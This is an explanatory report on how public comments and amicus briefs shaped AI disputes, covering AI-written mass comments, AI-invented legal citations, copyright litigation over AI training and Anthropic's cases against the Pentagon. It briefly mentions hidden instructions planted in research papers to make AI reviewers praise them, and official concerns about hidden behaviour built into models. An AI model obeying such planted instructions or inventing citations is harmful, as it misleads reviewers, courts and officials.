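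The other dispute concerns a rule phasing out gas water heaters around San Francisco. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters asking for more economic studies before the rule took effect. The Bay Area Council, a business-backed group, paid for the letters. Ten people whose names appeared on emails in that campaign told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not sent them. Agency staff noted the local opposition and in spring 2026 recommended a one-year delay. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council would not say what the money was for, and Takemura dates the disputed emails to 2025, so the donation doesn't show that Chevron paid for them.

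Eighty-five letters is a tiny number compared with the millions of comments the FCC has received, but it can look like a lot to a local agency that seldom hears from the public. Few such agencies have staff to check who sent the letters.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes produce references to cases or articles that do not exist, and lawyers have filed them in court. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were made up. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that another California appeals court has appointed a judge to investigate AI errors by prosecutors in four criminal cases. The judge will consider whether to penalise the district attorney.

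Experts have also submitted evidence containing AI fabrications. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, gave evidence in support of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. He had used an AI model to help draft his statement, which cited two articles that did not exist, and the judge excluded it in January 2025. In 2023 a group of Australian accounting academics apologised to a Senate inquiry into consulting firms because their submission accused firms of involvement in scandals that a chatbot had invented.

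In the Minnesota and Australian cases, an opponent or one of the accused firms had a strong reason to check. Opponents scrutinise amicus briefs less, so a false citation in one of many briefs on the same side could easily go unnoticed until a law clerk looks it up. Fabricated cases are easy to detect by searching a legal database, but a real study that a model has summarised wrongly is harder to catch.

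### What cheap, fluent text does to old signals

Officials could once infer from an individually worded letter that its writer had cared enough to spend perhaps an hour on it and understood the proposal well enough to discuss it. A form letter was much weaker evidence of either, because signing one takes a few seconds. AI can give every copy of a form letter different wording, so officials can no longer tell the two kinds of letter apart by reading them.

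Suppose an agency receives 500 individually worded letters from small farmers who say that a rule would ruin them. If each letter took an hour to write, the letters are good evidence that several hundred farmers are worried. But if a consultant could have produced all 500 in an afternoon, a careful official will discount them, even if every one is genuine. This hurts small farmers more than large companies, which have other ways to get officials' attention.

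AI drafting also helps people who were at an unfair disadvantage when clear writing and legal references marked a comment as serious. Someone with useful experience but poor written English can now send a clear comment, and a small charity can get help with legal references. In the study of financial rules by Carpenter and colleagues, such references came mostly from wealthy organisations. AI does less to narrow the gap in evidence, since a charity still cannot see a company's test results.

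Some signs of genuine participation remain hard to fake, such as attending a meeting. About 250 people joined the South Coast board's meeting, online or in person. Commenters can also supply data that officials can check, or sign as an organisation with a reputation to lose.

### Using AI to sort the comments

Agencies are also using AI to read comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative model to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by category and sentiment. This creates a legal risk because agencies have to give reasons for their decisions, and it is generally hard to explain how a model reached a conclusion. Lee does not report either agency's error rate.

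The British government reported in 2025 that its tool, Consult, had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with results nearly identical to those of officials. That is a good result for summarising what most people think, but a court can strike down an American agency's rule because the agency missed one significant comment. Suppose 50 of 20,000 comments each raise a different point that the agency must answer, and a tool has a 95% chance of finding each one. It will miss two or three on average, and the chance that it finds all 50 is only about 8%.

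Sorting by sentiment can also discard the useful part of a comment. The 69-page comment on the water rule supported the proposal but asked for three changes. A tool that recorded only "supports" would leave out those changes, which the agency needed to consider.

Commenters will probably learn to write for the software that processes their submissions. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the papers, and commenters could hide similar instructions in submissions to an agency.

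Some judges' staff have also used AI. Two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders in 2025 and later acknowledged that an intern or clerk had drafted them with AI tools.

### Possible defences

In 2023 President Biden told the White House office that reviews regulations to consider issuing guidance on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments (Revesz (2024), in *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process*). A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require every agency to set a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments. Each of the main options for handling such comments would stop some abuse but also shut out or discount some genuine commenters.

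| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Whom it would wrongly exclude or discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Invented and borrowed names | Real people who approve a letter they haven't read | Whistleblowers, and people without internet access |
| Grouping of duplicates | One letter counting as thousands | Copies that AI has reworded | People who add their own experience to a form letter |
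| Weighing reasons instead of counts | Inflated numbers | Fluent arguments with weak evidence | People who can describe a preference but not argue for it |
| Disclosure of AI use | Undeclared use by honest filers | Anyone willing to lie | People who use AI to translate or because of a disability |

The South Coast agency is considering a secure comment portal, and Planning Magazine reports that it may require proof that a sender is human. Such checks have to happen when the comment arrives. If the agency had discarded every email whose sender didn't answer its enquiry, it would have thrown out 167 of the 172 without knowing how many were genuine. Identity checks would also deter some of the most useful witnesses in AI disputes, such as employees who want to report a safety problem at their own company. An agency could reduce this harm by verifying names privately and publishing comments without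 them.

The EPA already uses software to group letters with nearly the same text, and it posts one copy with the number received. A bill before the House Oversight Committee (2024) would have required agencies to label mass comments in a form that both people and software can read. On a technical question, letters from a single draft together count as about one independent opinion. But each can still express a sincere preference, so the agency should keep the count. To catch reworded copies, an agency would have to group letters by meaning, but this would also make 300 nurses who had separately noticed the same fault look like a campaign.

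The law already pushes agencies to weigh reasons. In response to several mass campaigns, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a rough tally of comments could show public interest in a topic, but that it had to decide on the facts and the law. This makes faking large numbers of comments less worthwhile, though elected boards like the South Coast's may still respond to the numbers. Discounting numbers works badly when they are part of the facts, as with the telemarketing rule, where the number of people bothered by calls was a good reason to act.

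Disclosure is hard to enforce because AI-writing detectors make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 comments are undeclared machine text, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 900 machine-written comments and 950 human ones, so if an agency deleted every flagged comment, just over half of those deleted would be from people.

A better option for courts is to make filers responsible for the sources in their briefs, however they drafted the text. A court could require a link or copy for every authority and study that a brief cites. This would catch invented references without the court having to detect AI. The main burden would fall on people without lawyers, who may not have access to legal databases, but the court could exempt them and look up their citations itself.

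## Rights holders against developers over copyright and AI training

Rights holders and developers disagree over whether a company needs permission to train an AI model on copyrighted work. Both sides have filed amicus briefs in American courts, answered an inquiry by the US Copyright Office and responded to a British government consultation. Rights holders were on the winning side of the main American appeal and helped to stop a change in British law, but their submissions had a much clearer effect in Britain.

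### The dispute over Westlaw's headnotes

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* led to the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training is fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Nobody owns copyright in court opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of each opinion's points of law.

Ross was a start-up whose search engine answered plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase built thousands of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had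 linked to the headnote.

A memo writer could turn an invented headnote such as "A landlord who changes the locks without notice breaches the lease" into the question "Does a landlord breach the lease by changing the locks without notice?" and offer the linked passage as the best answer. The program learned from many such pairs which passages answer which questions. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, but Ross advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

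In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, largely refused to decide the case without a trial. He changed his mind in February 2025, ruling that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute, according to ABA Journal, and leaving the rest for trial. He also rejected Ross's fair use defence. At both sides' request, he then let the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, consider before the trial whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair.

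The four fair use factors are the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Under the purpose factor, judges ask whether the copier transformed the material to serve a new purpose or only used it for the same purpose as the original.

### Ten briefs for Ross and twelve for Thomson Reuters

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists 22 amicus briefs on the docket of *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The blog's author discloses having taken part in one of the briefs for Ross. The table sorts the briefs by who filed them.

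| Kind of filer | For Ross | For Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Law professors | 2 | 1 |
| Other individuals, including technical experts | 3 | 1 |
| Technology companies and their associations | 2 | 0 |
| Digital rights, library and authors' groups | 2 | 0 |
| Publishers, studios, record companies and other rights holders | 0 | 7 |
| Think tanks and other organisations | 1 | 3 |

Ross's supporters came from more kinds of organisation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, filed a brief with two library associations, the Internet Archive and two other non-profits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association filed another with two more technology trade groups. Randy Goebel, a computer scientist who works on AI and law, filed the most clearly technical brief with Larry Ullman.

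Rights holders wrote most of the briefs for Thomson Reuters. They included five film studios, the record companies' and music publishers' associations, the book publishers' association and the News/Media Alliance. None of these sells legal research. They filed because a ruling that let Ross train on headnotes might also have let other companies train on films, songs and news stories. RELX, which also supported Thomson Reuters, did have a direct interest. It owns LexisNexis, which is Westlaw's main competitor and sells its own headnotes.

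Copyright professors disagreed. The *Brief of Copyright Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant* (2025) called Ross's purpose "highly transformative", while fifteen other professors signed the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) in support of Thomson Reuters. A judge who saw only one brief might have taken its position for the view of the field. Together, the briefs showed that specialists were divided, but not how many held each view.

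### What the supporting briefs argued

IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025) reports that Ross and several of its amici relied on *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, a 2020 case in which the Supreme Court said that "no one can own the law". Public.Resource.Org, which won that case, cosigned the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief. The precedent helps Ross less than the quotation suggests, because the notes in the Georgia case were the work of a body acting for the state legislature, whereas private editors write Westlaw's.

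One brief compared Ross to students who sketch famous paintings or translate passages for practice, since nobody buys their copies instead of the originals.

A law clinic at Stanford made the most detailed case that Ross had transformed the headnotes. It represented other legal research companies and the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court opinions for free, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). According to Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025), the brief argues that Ross used the headnotes to produce a better search engine that contained none of them. It also argues that headnotes are among the less creative kinds of writing, which gives others more freedom to copy them, and that Ross's program does not replace them because it finds cases rather than summarising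 points of law.

One brief supporting Thomson Reuters argued that courts had protected headnotes for over a century and that a narrower copyright law would hurt creators well outside legal publishing. The Phoenix Center (2025), a think tank, also filed in support of the company.

Ross's supporters had all filed by 29 September 2025 and Thomson Reuters's by 26 November, so only Thomson Reuters's supporters could respond to the other side's amici. Ross had one reply brief, in December, to answer both Thomson Reuters and its twelve amici.

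### How the court answered them

The three judges ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross had presented the case as being about the future of AI legal technology, when it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges relied on undisputed evidence to decide whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross had used them fairly.

| Argument | Who made it | The court's answer |
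|---|---|---|
| Headnotes are too close to the law itself to be protected | Ross and several of its amici | Editors chose what to include and how to put it, which is creative enough |
| Ross used the headnotes only inside the training process | Ross, the legal research platforms | That made a slight difference to the use at most |
| Search and summary are different purposes | The legal research platforms | Ross's purpose was highly similar |
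| Ross copied in order to compete with Westlaw | Thomson Reuters, Judge Bibas | Accepted |

The quotations in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI* (2026) show that the court took the training argument seriously, accepting that this intermediate step "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But it called the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross had trained the program to benefit its own legal research platform.

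The judges therefore heard and rejected the main argument of the losing side's amici. It is harder to say whether the winning side's amici persuaded them. Thomson Reuters had already argued in its own brief that Ross copied to build a competing product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reuters Urges Third Circuit to Back Win Over AI Fair Use Claim* (2025). It filed that brief on 19 November, before any of its amici filed theirs, and Bibas had reached the same conclusion nine months earlier. The judges could have taken the argument from any of these sources, or worked it out from Ross's advertisements.

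The opinion's statement of the facts cites the trial record but no amicus briefs. The amici also had less to teach the judges than they would in a case about a large language model. Ross did not dispute on appeal that its contractors had copied the headnotes, the court needed only a short footnote to explain machine learning, and it did not have to resolve how much text a model memorises.

The judges' questions are a better guide to what influenced them than the number of briefs. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the June hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, they also asked about Ross's attempts to get the material through the law firm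 Dentons and whether bad faith matters to fair use.

In April 2026, after all the amici in *Ross* had filed, the Third Circuit held that the company UpCodes was probably allowed to post technical standards online for free once governments had written them into law (U.S. Copyright Office, *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*). Three weeks later the court ordered the parties in *Ross* to explain in seven pages what that ruling meant for their case (Third Circuit, 2026). The order did not invite amici to respond, although a group of standards organisations had filed a brief in *Ross* and had an obvious interest in the answer.

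The amici may have influenced how widely the ruling applies. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. Generative models produce new text or images, whereas Ross's program only returned passages from existing opinions. Briefs from film studios, record companies and technology associations would have shown the judges that other industries were waiting to use the ruling, which gave them a reason to limit it. However, judges often avoid questions they don't need to decide, and these judges almost certainly knew about the many other AI lawsuits, so they might have limited the ruling without the briefs. A record of which briefs the judges discussed would settle this, but courts do not release such records.

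### The national security argument

Ross also tried to connect its case to national security, both in its opening brief and in a March 2026 letter to the judges about Anthropic's lawsuits against the Department of War. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross argued the country's security depended on letting companies train AI models because the government relied heavily on them. Anthropic's filings concerned its exclusion from government work, which has little bearing on the dispute over headnotes.

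Ross gained stronger support in September, when the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed a statement of interest in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI, arguing that training language models on written works is fair use. Federal law lets the department file such statements in any US court without the judge's permission. The department cited presidential orders on American leadership in AI as the reason for its interest. Ross told the Third Circuit about the statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

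The court ruled against Ross four weeks after the department's statement. This is weak evidence that the executive branch's views carry little weight with judges, because the statement was about language models, the department had not filed in *Ross*, and the judges had heard argument in June and may already have drafted their opinion.

### How each side explained the result

After the ruling, each side discussed the law and its consequences more than its own part in the case. The Copyright Alliance had filed in support of Thomson Reuters, and Madigan (2026) gives its view in the title *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The article treats a decision about an "ordinary" case as a warning to generative AI companies, which the court deliberately did not discuss.

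Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to authors' work and had filed in support of Ross, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. For example, if there are only two or three sensible ways to say that changing the locks breaches a lease, protecting one of them comes close to protecting the rule itself.

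Ross asked the Third Circuit for time to seek a rehearing, saying the court's opinion was "the first appellate case to address" whether AI training is fair use (PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026)). In November it petitioned the full court, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). If the court agrees to rehear the case, both groups of amici will be able to file again.

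### The Copyright Office's study

The US Copyright Office registers copyrights and advises Congress, but it has no power to decide whether AI training is fair use. It opened an inquiry into AI in August 2023, received more than 10,000 comments, and published its findings in several parts. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* describes the third part, on training, which came out on 9 May 2025.

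The Office treated the comments in that report as evidence and argument, not as votes. On each question it generally set out what developers and rights holders had said, named them in footnotes, and then gave its own view. It agreed with developers that training would often be transformative, but rejected their claim that training is fair because it resembles human learning. It also concluded that companies go beyond fair use when they take huge numbers of works, especially from pirate sites, to produce material that competes with the originals.

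The Office recommended letting the market for training licences develop without government intervention. Most commenters who discussed a compulsory licence, under which the law sets the terms and owners cannot refuse, had opposed one. Developers and rights holders disagree about nearly everything else, so the agreement among many of them deserved some weight, though each may have had its own commercial reasons.

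The most disputed part of the report concerns market dilution, the idea that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market even if it copies no particular work. Suppose readers buy 100,000 romance novels a year, spread evenly over 100 titles, so that each sells 1,000 copies. If a company trains a model on those novels and uses it to publish 300 more, and the same total sales are spread evenly over all 400, each title sells 250. The human authors lose three-quarters of their sales, even if the new books contain none of their sentences. Opponents reply that 300 new human novelists would have the same effect, and copyright does not protect authors from that competition.

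The Office accepted the theory but conceded that it was in "uncharted territory". *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, goes further than most critics by calling the Office's view unconstitutional.

### Whether the report changed any ruling

Six weeks later, two federal judges in San Francisco reached different conclusions about dilution. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use and compared the authors' complaint to one about schools teaching children to write. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought dilution would often make training unlawful, but ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no real evidence of it.

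The dates don't support crediting Chhabria's reasoning to the rights holders who had pressed the idea on the Copyright Office. At a hearing on 1 May 2025, eight days before the Office published its report, he told Meta's lawyers that the company's products could destroy the market for an author's work. The report therefore cannot have given him the idea, though it may have made him more confident in it.

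*Training on Trial* (2026) explains that the judges also disagreed about pirated books. Alsup held that Anthropic had infringed copyright by building a library from pirate sites, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Chhabria did not treat Meta's use of such sites as decisive. Rights holders therefore received their largest payment in these cases because of how Anthropic had obtained its books, even though Alsup had rejected their main argument about training.

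### When the government contradicts its own experts

On 8 May 2025, President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, whose role included appointing the Register, the head of the Copyright Office. The Office published its report on AI training the next day, and the White House dismissed the Register, Shira Perlmutter, the day after that. Perlmutter's supporters blamed the report. The timing is consistent with their explanation, but Hayden was dismissed before the report appeared, so Perlmutter's dismissal may also have been part of the administration's wider effort to replace senior officials.

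Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a lawfully appointed Librarian could remove the Register and that the president had no power to install a Justice Department official as acting Librarian. A trial judge refused to reinstate her, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to let her work while her appeal continued. The administration asked the Supreme Court to step in. In January 2026 the justices postponed a decision until they had ruled on the president's power to dismiss two other officials, and she kept her post in the meantime.

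This makes it less clear what the 10,000 comments achieved. The report is not binding, so it can influence a judge only if its reasoning is persuasive, and the dismissal of its main author does not weaken that reasoning. The comments are still public, so a judge can check whether the Office described the evidence fairly. But after the dismissal, later officials may think it risky to reach an unwelcome conclusion, even when the evidence supports it.

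The Justice Department's statement of September 2026 shows how easily a government can set such a study aside. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), the department called dilution "deeply flawed". It argued that courts should judge a model's output as a separate use from training, and that a new work in the same genre as an old one does not cause the kind of harm that copyright law recognises. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports that the statement attacks Chhabria's ruling by name. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes the statement as apparently the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases.

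The department held no public consultation first. A judge in New York now has two conflicting documents on dilution from the same government, one based on more than 10,000 public comments and the other on the administration's policy, and does not have to defer to either. If process matters, the Copyright Office's report deserves more weight on facts, such as how training works and what licences exist. The comments add much less on the legal question of whether dilution counts as harm, because the judge can read the statute and the precedents directly.

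Advocates have responded by looking for friendlier officials. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House, which was collecting views for a national AI plan, to protect training as fair use, and more than 400 people from film and music wrote to oppose the proposal. Organisations that can afford to lobby several offices lose little when one office loses influence, but an illustrator who answered only the Copyright Office's questions in 2023 may not get another chance to be heard.

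### The British consultation

In December 2024 the British government asked for views on four options for copyright and AI training. It could leave the law alone, require a licence for all training, let developers train on anything they could lawfully access, or allow such training unless the copyright owner had opted out. It said it preferred the opt-out, combined with a duty on developers to be more open about their training data.

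Rights holders campaigned well beyond the consultation itself. On its closing day, 25 February 2025, newspapers printed the same protest across their front pages and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios. Unions and authors' societies urged their members to respond. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose what they train on, but the government removed the measure each time. That June, Parliament instead passed a law requiring ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment within nine months.

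The government received more than 11,500 responses. Among people who used the online questionnaire, 88% wanted a licence in every case, 7% wanted no change, and 3% chose the government's preferred option. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option and would not reform the law until it was confident that a change would meet its aims for the economy and the public.

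The ministers' change of position is better evidence of influence than anything in *Ross*, because they had published their intention before the responses arrived and then gave it up. The percentages mean little. The 88% reflects who took part more than it reflects public opinion, because creators' organisations had encouraged people to respond, and a company such as Google counts as one response. Officials probably learned more from the reasons respondents gave. Many made claims that the government could check, including that no reliable technical method existed for opting out and that owners cannot opt out copies of a work already on other people's websites.

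The preferred option also had few defenders among developers. OpenAI and Google told ministers that they wanted a broad exception without the opt-out. The government could easily drop a compromise that neither camp would defend, and pressure from the newspapers and the Lords made it politically difficult to keep. The outcome might have been different if only one of these pressures had existed, and the official record does not show how much each contributed.

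Rights holders blocked the exception but did not get the disclosure duty they wanted. Existing law generally requires a licence for commercial training in Britain but does little about training elsewhere. Getty Images lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained its image generator in Britain, so it dropped its claim that the training infringed copyright. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of Getty's remaining claims. The Delhi judge in ANI's case against OpenAI was more willing, at least provisionally, to apply Indian law to foreign servers.

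## The briefs for Anthropic in its two cases against the Pentagon

Nearly every outsider who filed a brief in Anthropic's two cases against the US Department of War, the current name of the Defense Department, supported the company, whereas the copyright cases drew organised outsiders on both sides. Anthropic won in a trial court in California and lost in an appeals court in Washington.

### The dispute

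American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Department of War asked the company in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude could not yet do either safely. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. One defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

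The Department argued that the military, not a supplier, must decide which lawful missions to carry out with the tools it buys. Officials said they had to be able to trust the maker of an AI model, because the model is a black box and its maker could build hidden behaviour into it. They gave several reasons for losing that trust. Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, and had said that officials would have to call it in real time to get an exception. One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and the company had aired the dispute in the press during private talks. The government said its measures responded to Anthropic's contract terms, not its speech. Both sides agreed that the Department was free to stop buying Claude.

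### Who filed

*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) summarised most of the California briefs the day before the hearing. The table adds two groups that the judge cited.

| Filer | What the filer could claim to know | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity | How current AI systems behave, and how people in the industry discuss them | The measures would discourage debate about AI risks, and Anthropic's two limits were justified |
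| Former military leaders, including service secretaries | How the armed forces work with suppliers | The designation lacked a legal basis and would harm readiness |
| Microsoft | Its own Pentagon contracts and its partnership with Anthropic | A pause would avoid disruption and leave room for a settlement |
| ACT, a trade association for small developers | Its members' use of Claude | Small firms could not tell what the ban covered |
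| Other technology trade associations | Their members' government contracts | Members did not know whether the Department would reject products containing code written by Claude |
| Free-speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute | First Amendment law | The government was punishing speech |
| Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor | The supply-chain statutes | Congress was mainly concerned with secret threats, not open bargaining |
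| Investors who choose companies by their values | Their own investment decisions | The measures would discourage the corporate speech they rely on |
| Catholic theologians and ethicists | The Church's moral teaching | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are reasonable |
| A union of federal employees | The administration's treatment of other critics | The administration uses national security as a pretext |
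| Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups | Human rights law and the law of war | Supported neither side, and accused both of committing war crimes together |

Much of the material in these briefs was legal argument. Several groups described their own situation, and a trade association is a reasonable source on whether its members are confused. The former military leaders' claim about readiness was a forecast. Only the employees had mainly technical qualifications.

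Nobody on Lima-Strong and Hendrix's list supported the government. The only person who did so in the Washington case was Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. After Anthropic's final victory in California, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that judges must be able to review national security decisions. But he thought the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

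The imbalance in the briefs is poor evidence of how experts overall were divided. The government has its own lawyers and military advisers, so it needs less outside help than a company does. Firms that hoped for Pentagon contracts had reason to keep quiet whichever side they favoured. Some retired officers presumably believe that no supplier should restrict a lawful operation, but nobody organised them to tell the judge.

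### How the judge used the briefs in March

Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026. To get one, a party must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm a later judgment cannot repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour it. Lin cited amici at most stages of the ruling, but never on the main legal questions.

| Part of the ruling | Amici she cited | What else supported the finding |
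|---|---|---|
| Introduction | One brief, which she did not name, for the phrase "attempted corporate murder" | Anthropic's evidence that the measures would cripple it |
| Background on how customers use Claude | ACT | A statement from Anthropic |
| Effects of the measures so far | ACT, other trade associations, the employees | Anthropic's evidence of lost and delayed contracts |
| Whether the measures would deter speech | The employees, the investors | The government did not dispute the point |
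| The statute, fair procedure and the Department's reasoning | None | The statute's text and the Department's own records |
| The public interest | Former military leaders, the employees, ACT | The likely breach of the Constitution |

Before considering the public interest, Lin had found that Anthropic would probably win on free speech, fair procedure and the statute. She followed precedents under which a likely constitutional violation tips the remaining factors "decisively". The government's main objection, that a hostile company might sabotage national security systems, failed because her order did not require the Department to keep using Claude. She added only afterwards that amici had "credibly described" harm to the public, including the former military leaders' warning that the measures "will materially detract from military readiness". That forecast was an amicus fact, since nobody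 had tested it. Lin would almost certainly have reached the same result if none of the three groups had filed.

ACT described its part differently. ACT | The App Association's *U.S. District Judge Rita Lin Cites Small Tech Concerns* stated that Lin had relied on the concerns in ACT's brief "as justification for her decision", and listed three passages. Lin did cite the brief in all three, and the last is among her reasons on the public interest. But the other two citations do not show that the brief influenced her decision, since one supports only a background sentence about how customers use Claude and the other describes developers' uncertainty.

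Lin called ACT a nonprofit advocacy group for small developers. Lima-Strong and Hendrix note reports that Apple quietly provides most of its funding. Small developers may well have been confused regardless of who paid for the brief, but a judge might want to know about the funding when deciding how much weight to give their association.

Rozenshtein's brief is more likely to have influenced Lin, although she did not cite it. He argued that Congress had largely aimed the statute at threats that operate in secret, and she held that it covers covert acts and hacks, not positions a company takes openly in negotiations. She could also have reached that reading from the words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute, or from the Senate committee report she quoted. Anthropic itself had argued that the designation went beyond the statute.

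### The final ruling in California

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She also decided that a permanent injunction was appropriate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cited amici in only two places in 59 pages, and no longer mentioned ACT or the former military leaders.

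Lin first cited the amicus briefs under the heading "The Undisputed Facts", where she quoted trade associations on terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and 38 employees on the threat to professional debate. She cited both groups again on whether the measures would deter speech, a point the government still did not dispute. As in March, she cited no amicus directly on the statute, fair procedure or the quality of the Department's reasoning.

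Sworn statements from Anthropic's staff mattered far more. The Department had warned in its main memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and that the Department and its contractors test each new model before using it. The government could have rebutted this with its own evidence, but instead shifted to the risk that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin treated the original warning as unfounded. The most important technical claim in the case therefore came from one of the parties.

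### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic challenged the designation under the second statute directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges admitted twelve amicus briefs but cited none in their reasoning. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of suppliers during an armed conflict.

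Some of the twelve briefs came from groups whose accounts of wider harm Lin had cited two weeks earlier, including ACT, the investors and the AI companies' employees. The appeals judges instead quoted a public statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the "vast majority" of its customers would be unaffected. They evidently found this statement, which weakened Anthropic's own case, more useful than its supporters' predictions.

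The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists 15 amicus briefs for Anthropic at the main stage and one, Thayer's, for the government. Fourteen of the 15 came to about 60,000 words, compared with about 13,000 for each party's main brief. Anthropic lost, although its lead of 14 briefs was the same as the winning side's in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the psychotherapists' case that Justice Scalia complained about.

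On 25 September 2026 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had filed in support of Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

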